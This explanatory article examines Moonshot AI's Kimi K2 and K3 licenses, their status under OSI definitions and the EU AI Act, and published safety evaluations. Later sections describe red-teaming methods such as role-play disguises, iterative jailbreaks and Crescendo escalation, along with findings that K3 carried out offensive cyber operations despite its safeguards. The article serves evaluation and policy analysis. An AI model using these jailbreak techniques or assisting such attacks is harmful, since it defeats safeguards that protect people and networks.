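ScanCode LicenseDB, a database that helps companies identify the licenses in the code they use, lists the same license as *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* and categorizes it as "Permissive". This does not contradict Willison, because "permissive" refers to how little a license requires, especially whether people may release their modified versions under other terms. The K2 license is permissive in that sense for practically everyone. Its ScanCode identifier begins with "LicenseRef", the prefix for licenses missing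 from SPDX, the standard list that software tools share.

The term "open-weight" avoids the dispute.

### An open license and an open model

Even with the unmodified MIT License, K2 would not have met the OSI's Open Source AI Definition. The OSI published that definition in 2024 because its older Open Source Definition (OSD) assumes that a program has source code. Criterion 2 of the OSD requires a program to be available in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. For ordinary software that is the text the programmers wrote, but for a model it could be either the weights, which developers adjust when they fine-tune, or the data and code needed to retrain it.

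The Open Source AI Definition requires a developer to release the weights, the code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Moonshot released the weights but described the data only in outline.

In a June 2025 message, which Enriquez (2025) reposted in *License-discuss Digest, Vol 148, Issue 5*, Brian Behlendorf thought it acceptable that a new permissive model license from the Linux Foundation does not require publication of the training data. He pointed out that the Linux kernel project has long accepted firmware updates whose source is closed. He also said it was unclear why developers could not release weights under existing permissive licenses. On that view, the unmodified MIT License would have been enough for K2, and the display clause is the only obstacle to counting its license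 as open source.

Behlendorf also sensed a split between generations of developers that "threatens to sideline OSI". Moonshot's description of K2 as "open-source" is consistent with that concern, because the company uses the term as other AI companies do and ignores both of the OSI's definitions.

### What depends on the answer in the European Union

Whether a model counts as open source can change its provider's legal duties in the European Union, while in most other places a company that wrongly uses the label risks little more than criticism. The EU's AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some of its obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models.

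Moonshot is such a provider, even though it is based in China and charges nothing for the weights. Under guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued a week after K2's release, a developer places a model on the EU market by uploading it to a public repository for download there. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens, the pieces of text in the training data. For K2's 32 billion active parameters and the 15.5 trillion tokens Moonshot reported, the estimate is about 3 × 10^24 operations, or thirty times the threshold.

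The exemption removes three obligations. The provider does not have to:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training and testing for the authorities;
- supply documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems;
- appoint an authorized representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere.

The last of these is the most clearly relevant to a Chinese company. Whatever the license, Moonshot must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content.

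Models with "systemic risk" get no exemption. The law presumes such risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, roughly three times the estimate for the original K2, but the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Moonshot trained the later K2 models further, which brings them closer to the threshold.

### The display clause under the Commission's guidelines

The AI Act itself treats a license as free and open-source if it allows people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. Recital 102, an explanatory passage of the Act that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that a license may require users to credit the model's original provider. The guidelines also permit "restrictions ensuring attribution", but they list "usage restrictions triggered by user scale thresholds" among the terms that disqualify a license.

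Moonshot's clause requires attribution above a certain number of users, and the guidelines do not address that combination. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a summary by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists user-size thresholds among the forbidden restrictions. Read literally, that would disqualify the K2 license.

The Commission's full text is more favorable to Moonshot. It refers to thresholds that restrict *use*, and its example is a license that requires "additional licensing" above a certain number of monthly users. Meta's Llama license fits that description because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. By contrast, a company that exceeds Moonshot's threshold can keep using K2 as before, provided it displays the name. Since the Commission would accept a license that required everyone to give credit, it would need some further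 reason to reject one that required this of only a few. Its general conditions for licenses also have no equivalent of the OSD's flat ban on discrimination against groups.

A weaker argument against Moonshot concerns the credit itself. The guidelines describe attribution as naming the authors and keeping their copyright notice. "Kimi K2" is a product name, and displaying it prominently on another company's interface looks more like advertising than a notice in a file. If the clause required companies to use the name as their own brand, one of the two meanings Fontana considered, it would be hard to defend as attribution. If a line such as "built with Kimi K2" is enough, the K2 license probably qualifies as open source.

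It also meets the Commission's condition on payment, under which a developer loses the exemption if it charges for use of the model, including use above a certain scale. Moonshot charges nothing for K2's weights, and the guidelines allow a developer to sell optional services alongside a free model, as Moonshot does with its API. K2 may therefore count as open source under EU law while failing the OSI's definition.

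K3 almost certainly does not count as open source. The guidelines rule out licenses that make people obtain "separate commercial licences for specific use cases", which fairly describes the agreement Moonshot requires from large sellers of model access. The share of revenue Moonshot has sought from cloud companies would count as charging for use above a certain scale.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but appears to have left the exemption unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the exemption and restates it in its old form. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, reports that they rolled back nothing already in force.

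Moonshot has until 2 August 2027 to bring the original K2 into compliance, because K2 came out three weeks before the 2 August 2025 cutoff for the later deadline. The guidelines apply that deadline to such a model throughout its life, so Moonshot could argue that it also covers versions trained from K2's weights. A model that counts as new has no such grace period. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent model providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

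Companies that build closed products on Kimi cannot rely on Moonshot's exemption. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. By Cursor's figures, its own training of Composer 2 took about three times as much computing power as the Kimi base, or about nine times the threshold. Cursor would have to provide the documentation the EU requires for its part of the work. Because it does not release Composer 2's weights, it could not claim the open-source exemption even if Moonshot had used the standard MIT license.

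## What the license leaves unrestricted

Apart from the display clause, the Modified MIT License sets no limits on what people do with Kimi K2. Moonshot AI grants the right to deal in the software "without restriction", provided that users keep the notices. The license has no acceptable use policy or list of banned applications. Users may remove the refusals that Moonshot trained into the model, and Moonshot reserved no power to withdraw the license from someone who misuses the model.

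A company could therefore build a mass-surveillance system on K2 without breaching the license. If the system earned more than $20 million a month, the company would have to display the name "Kimi K2" to comply.

Ordinary law still applies, whatever the license permits. Someone who uses K2 to write fraudulent emails can be prosecuted for fraud without Moonshot's involvement. A use restriction would have given Moonshot its own legal claim, including against uses that are harmful but legal.

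### The rules for Moonshot's own service

People who use Kimi through Moonshot's website and apps must follow many more rules. Moonshot AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), effective from 21 January, forbid fraud, harassment, child exploitation and the promotion of terrorism. They also forbid social scoring, predicting from people's profiles alone whether they will commit crimes, and building facial-recognition databases without consent, all of which resemble practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits. Users may not try to get past the safety filters with adversarial prompts.

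Moonshot can enforce these rules because it runs the model itself. The terms let it close an account without notice, bar the user from registering again, and report violations to the authorities. According to Kimi Help Center's *Account suspension & appeals*, Moonshot can also revoke paid benefits, and users can appeal by email.

Some of the terms protect Moonshot's business by barring users from using the service to develop competing models or trying to discover the models behind it. These bans achieve little for K2, since anyone can download the weights and the license allows people to build a competitor from them.

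The rules that apply to a user depend on how they access the model. People who chat on Moonshot's website accept its terms of service, while those who download the weights and run them privately are bound only by the license, and Moonshot cannot see what they do. Customers of other hosts must follow those hosts' terms. NVIDIA's *kimi-k2.5* page puts its trial service under NVIDIA's own service terms and model license, and lists the Modified MIT License only as "Additional Information". Databricks forbids its customers to use Kimi models to build competing AI systems or to remove notices from them. Someone refused by every host can still run K2 on their own hardware if they can afford the equipment.

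### Licenses that forbid harmful uses

Other developers have attached rules of conduct to their weights. Meta's license for Llama 4, released in April 2025, incorporates an acceptable use policy that forbids military uses, espionage, the development of illegal weapons and the operation of critical infrastructure, among many other things. If a licensee breaches any term, Meta may end the license, and the licensee must then delete the model.

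Responsible AI Licenses, or RAILs, do more to bind later users. One of them, the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M license, accompanied the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. It prohibits uses such as giving medical advice and spreading false information to harm others. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must include the same restrictions in their own agreement with the recipient. The license counts a new model trained on the original's outputs to imitate it as a derivative, a case that Moonshot's license leaves unclear. It also reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely, although a developer has no obvious way to do that once somebody has a copy.

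DeepSeek used to have terms of this kind. The model license for its V3 weights, released in December 2024, banned any military use and required users to pass the restrictions on. DeepSeek then released R1 in January 2025 and an updated V3 in March under the plain MIT License. It kept its rules of conduct for the service it runs, and the *DeepSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* require companies that build on its API to make sure that their end users follow them too. When Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, its best-known Chinese rival was already releasing weights for any purpose and restricting only the use of its own service.

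Copying Meta's policy or a RAIL would have weakened Moonshot's claim that K2 is open source. Criterion 6 of the Open Source Definition forbids restrictions on fields of endeavor, including fields that most people consider harmful, so a license that bans weapons research fails it. One practical argument for this strictness is that a typical program combines components from many developers, and if each added a list of forbidden purposes, users would have to check every list.

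### Whether use restrictions would help

Use restrictions work best against companies that operate openly. If a firm advertised a Kimi-based system that helps landlords screen out tenants by ethnicity, terms like Meta's would let Moonshot end the firm's license and perhaps ask a court to stop it from using the model. The firm's lawyers would probably object to the product before it came to that. Developers can also learn from published restrictions what the model's maker regards as misuse, and a RAIL requires those restrictions to be passed on, so they reach people who never dealt with the maker.

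There is little evidence that such terms change behavior. Henderson and Lemley reported in 2024 that users often broke them, and that developers had suspended some accounts but none had sought damages or an injunction. Only a company that hosts the model can suspend an account. Henderson and Lemley also doubted that courts would enforce the terms, because of the same uncertainties about copyright and consent that weaken the display clause.

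Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a military chatbot on one of Meta's early Llama models. Meta said this use was unauthorized and violated its policy, but had no evident way to stop it. Within days, Meta announced that it would exempt American defense agencies and their contractors from its ban on military use.

Misuse is also harder to detect than a missing label. Cursor sold its product to the public, yet an outsider found Kimi in it only because an identifier revealed it. A criminal group that runs K2 on its own machines has no public product to inspect. Use restrictions would probably have kept some businesses away from surveillance or discrimination, but they would have done almost nothing to prevent cyberattacks or weapons development, because the likely offenders already ignore far more serious laws.

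### Moonshot's safety training and tests

Moonshot trained K2 to refuse harmful requests. According to its technical report, the company started with human-written prompts about risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. An attack model disguised these prompts, for example as role-play or academic discussion. A target model answered them, and a third model judged whether the request had got past the safeguards.

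Moonshot tested Kimi-K2-Instruct against three other open-weight models using Promptfoo, a program that generates hostile prompts. The tests covered harmful content, crime, misinformation, privacy and security, with five to eleven topics in each category. The crime category included chemical and biological weapons. Moonshot generated three prompts for each combination of topic and attack method, or six where the tests worked in both English and Chinese. Human reviewers then checked the results.

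K2 passed every test in which the prompt asked directly for help with a crime. It did much worse under "iterative jailbreak", an attack in which the program repeatedly revises a prompt to get around the model's refusals. The percentages of tests passed under that attack were:

| Category | Kimi-K2-Instruct | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 92 | 67 | 73 | 75 |
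| Crime | 58 | 21 | 26 | 53 |
| Misinformation | 64 | 54 | 84 | 70 |
| Privacy | 77 | 100 | 93 | 97 |
| Security | 44 | 61 | 44 | 78 |

K2 was clearly the best of the four models on harmful content, but the worst on privacy and tied for worst on security. Some of the comparisons are unreliable because there were so few prompts. The crime tests covered eleven topics with at most six prompts on each, so K2's score corresponds to 38 passes out of 66 and that of Qwen3, a model from Alibaba, to 35. A difference of three passes is too small to show that K2 is safer than Qwen3, although K2's lead over the DeepSeek models on crime is much too large to be chance. Under "Crescendo", an attack that starts with innocent questions and escalates, K2 passed 56 percent of the crime tests and Qwen3 passed 59 percent.

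Moonshot acknowledged that the human reviews were partly subjective. It also pointed out that a harmful prompt can lose its meaning after several rounds of rewriting, so the model may have passed some tests only because the attack no longer made sense.

The tests also covered only the model as Moonshot released it, but the license lets anyone modify it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) said in its assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, that people who host open-weight models themselves can circumvent the safeguards. With K2 they may not need to, because Moonshot also published Kimi-K2-Base, which has not had the safety training. The technical report gives no safety results for that version.

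Moonshot's model card for K2-Instruct lists scores for coding, mathematics and tool use, but none for safety. NVIDIA's own card for K2.5 leaves it to developers to ensure that the model meets safety and ethical standards before they deploy it. Moonshot has published even less about the agent it built on K2, which can use more than 20 tools, including a browser and a terminal. The *Kimi OK Computer* entry in the AI Agent Index, an MIT survey of AI agents, reports finding no safety framework, technical guardrails, safety evaluations or outside testing for the agent.

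### Independent evaluations

Government testers have published more about what Kimi models can do than about which requests they refuse. In November 2025, CAISI compared K2 Thinking with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, three DeepSeek models and two closed American models on eight benchmarks. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, K2 Thinking scored 50.5 percent, compared with 65.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 42.2 for gpt-oss and 36.7 for DeepSeek V3.1. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1 both scored 40 percent, and gpt-oss scored 49.5. The release therefore gave attackers at most a modest improvement on the open models they already had.

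CAISI also measured political censorship. When it asked questions in Chinese, K2 Thinking's answers matched about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7 percent in English. CAISI did not report whether the model would refuse to help with a crime or an attack.

A joint assessment of Kimi K3 by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations.

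K3 was also more capable than earlier open-weight models. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, it scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model for such work in June 2026. But K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

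The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real network could be harder to attack. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the scores compare the models' abilities and not their tendency to refuse.

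### Kimi K3 and the limits of openness

The two institutes published their findings on 23 July 2026. Moonshot released K3's weights four days later, as planned.

In November 2025, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, suggested, apparently half in jest, that a future model might be closed if models grew more dangerous. Moonshot does not appear to have said how dangerous a model would have to be. Moonshot still released K3, which was better at hacking than the previous month's leading open-weight model and did not refuse such work, so the remark is weak evidence of any plan to withhold weights.

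The Kimi K3 License does not ban particular purposes either. The license text on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page adds one requirement missing from the K2 license: "Licensee's use of the Software must comply with applicable laws and regulations." Because this is one of the license's numbered conditions, Moonshot could treat an illegal use as a breach. But the requirement does not cover harmful uses that are legal, and it does not specify which country's laws apply when a user in one country serves customers in another.

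This sentence may be another obstacle to counting K3 as open source. The annotations to criterion 5 of the Open Source Definition allow a license to remind users of legal restrictions such as export controls, but not to incorporate those restrictions. Moonshot went beyond a reminder by making compliance with the law a condition of the license.

Moonshot could impose stricter rules through the separate agreements that large hosts must sign before they offer K3. It could require them to block certain uses and stop serving customers who break the rules. These agreements would not bind people who download the weights and run K3 themselves.
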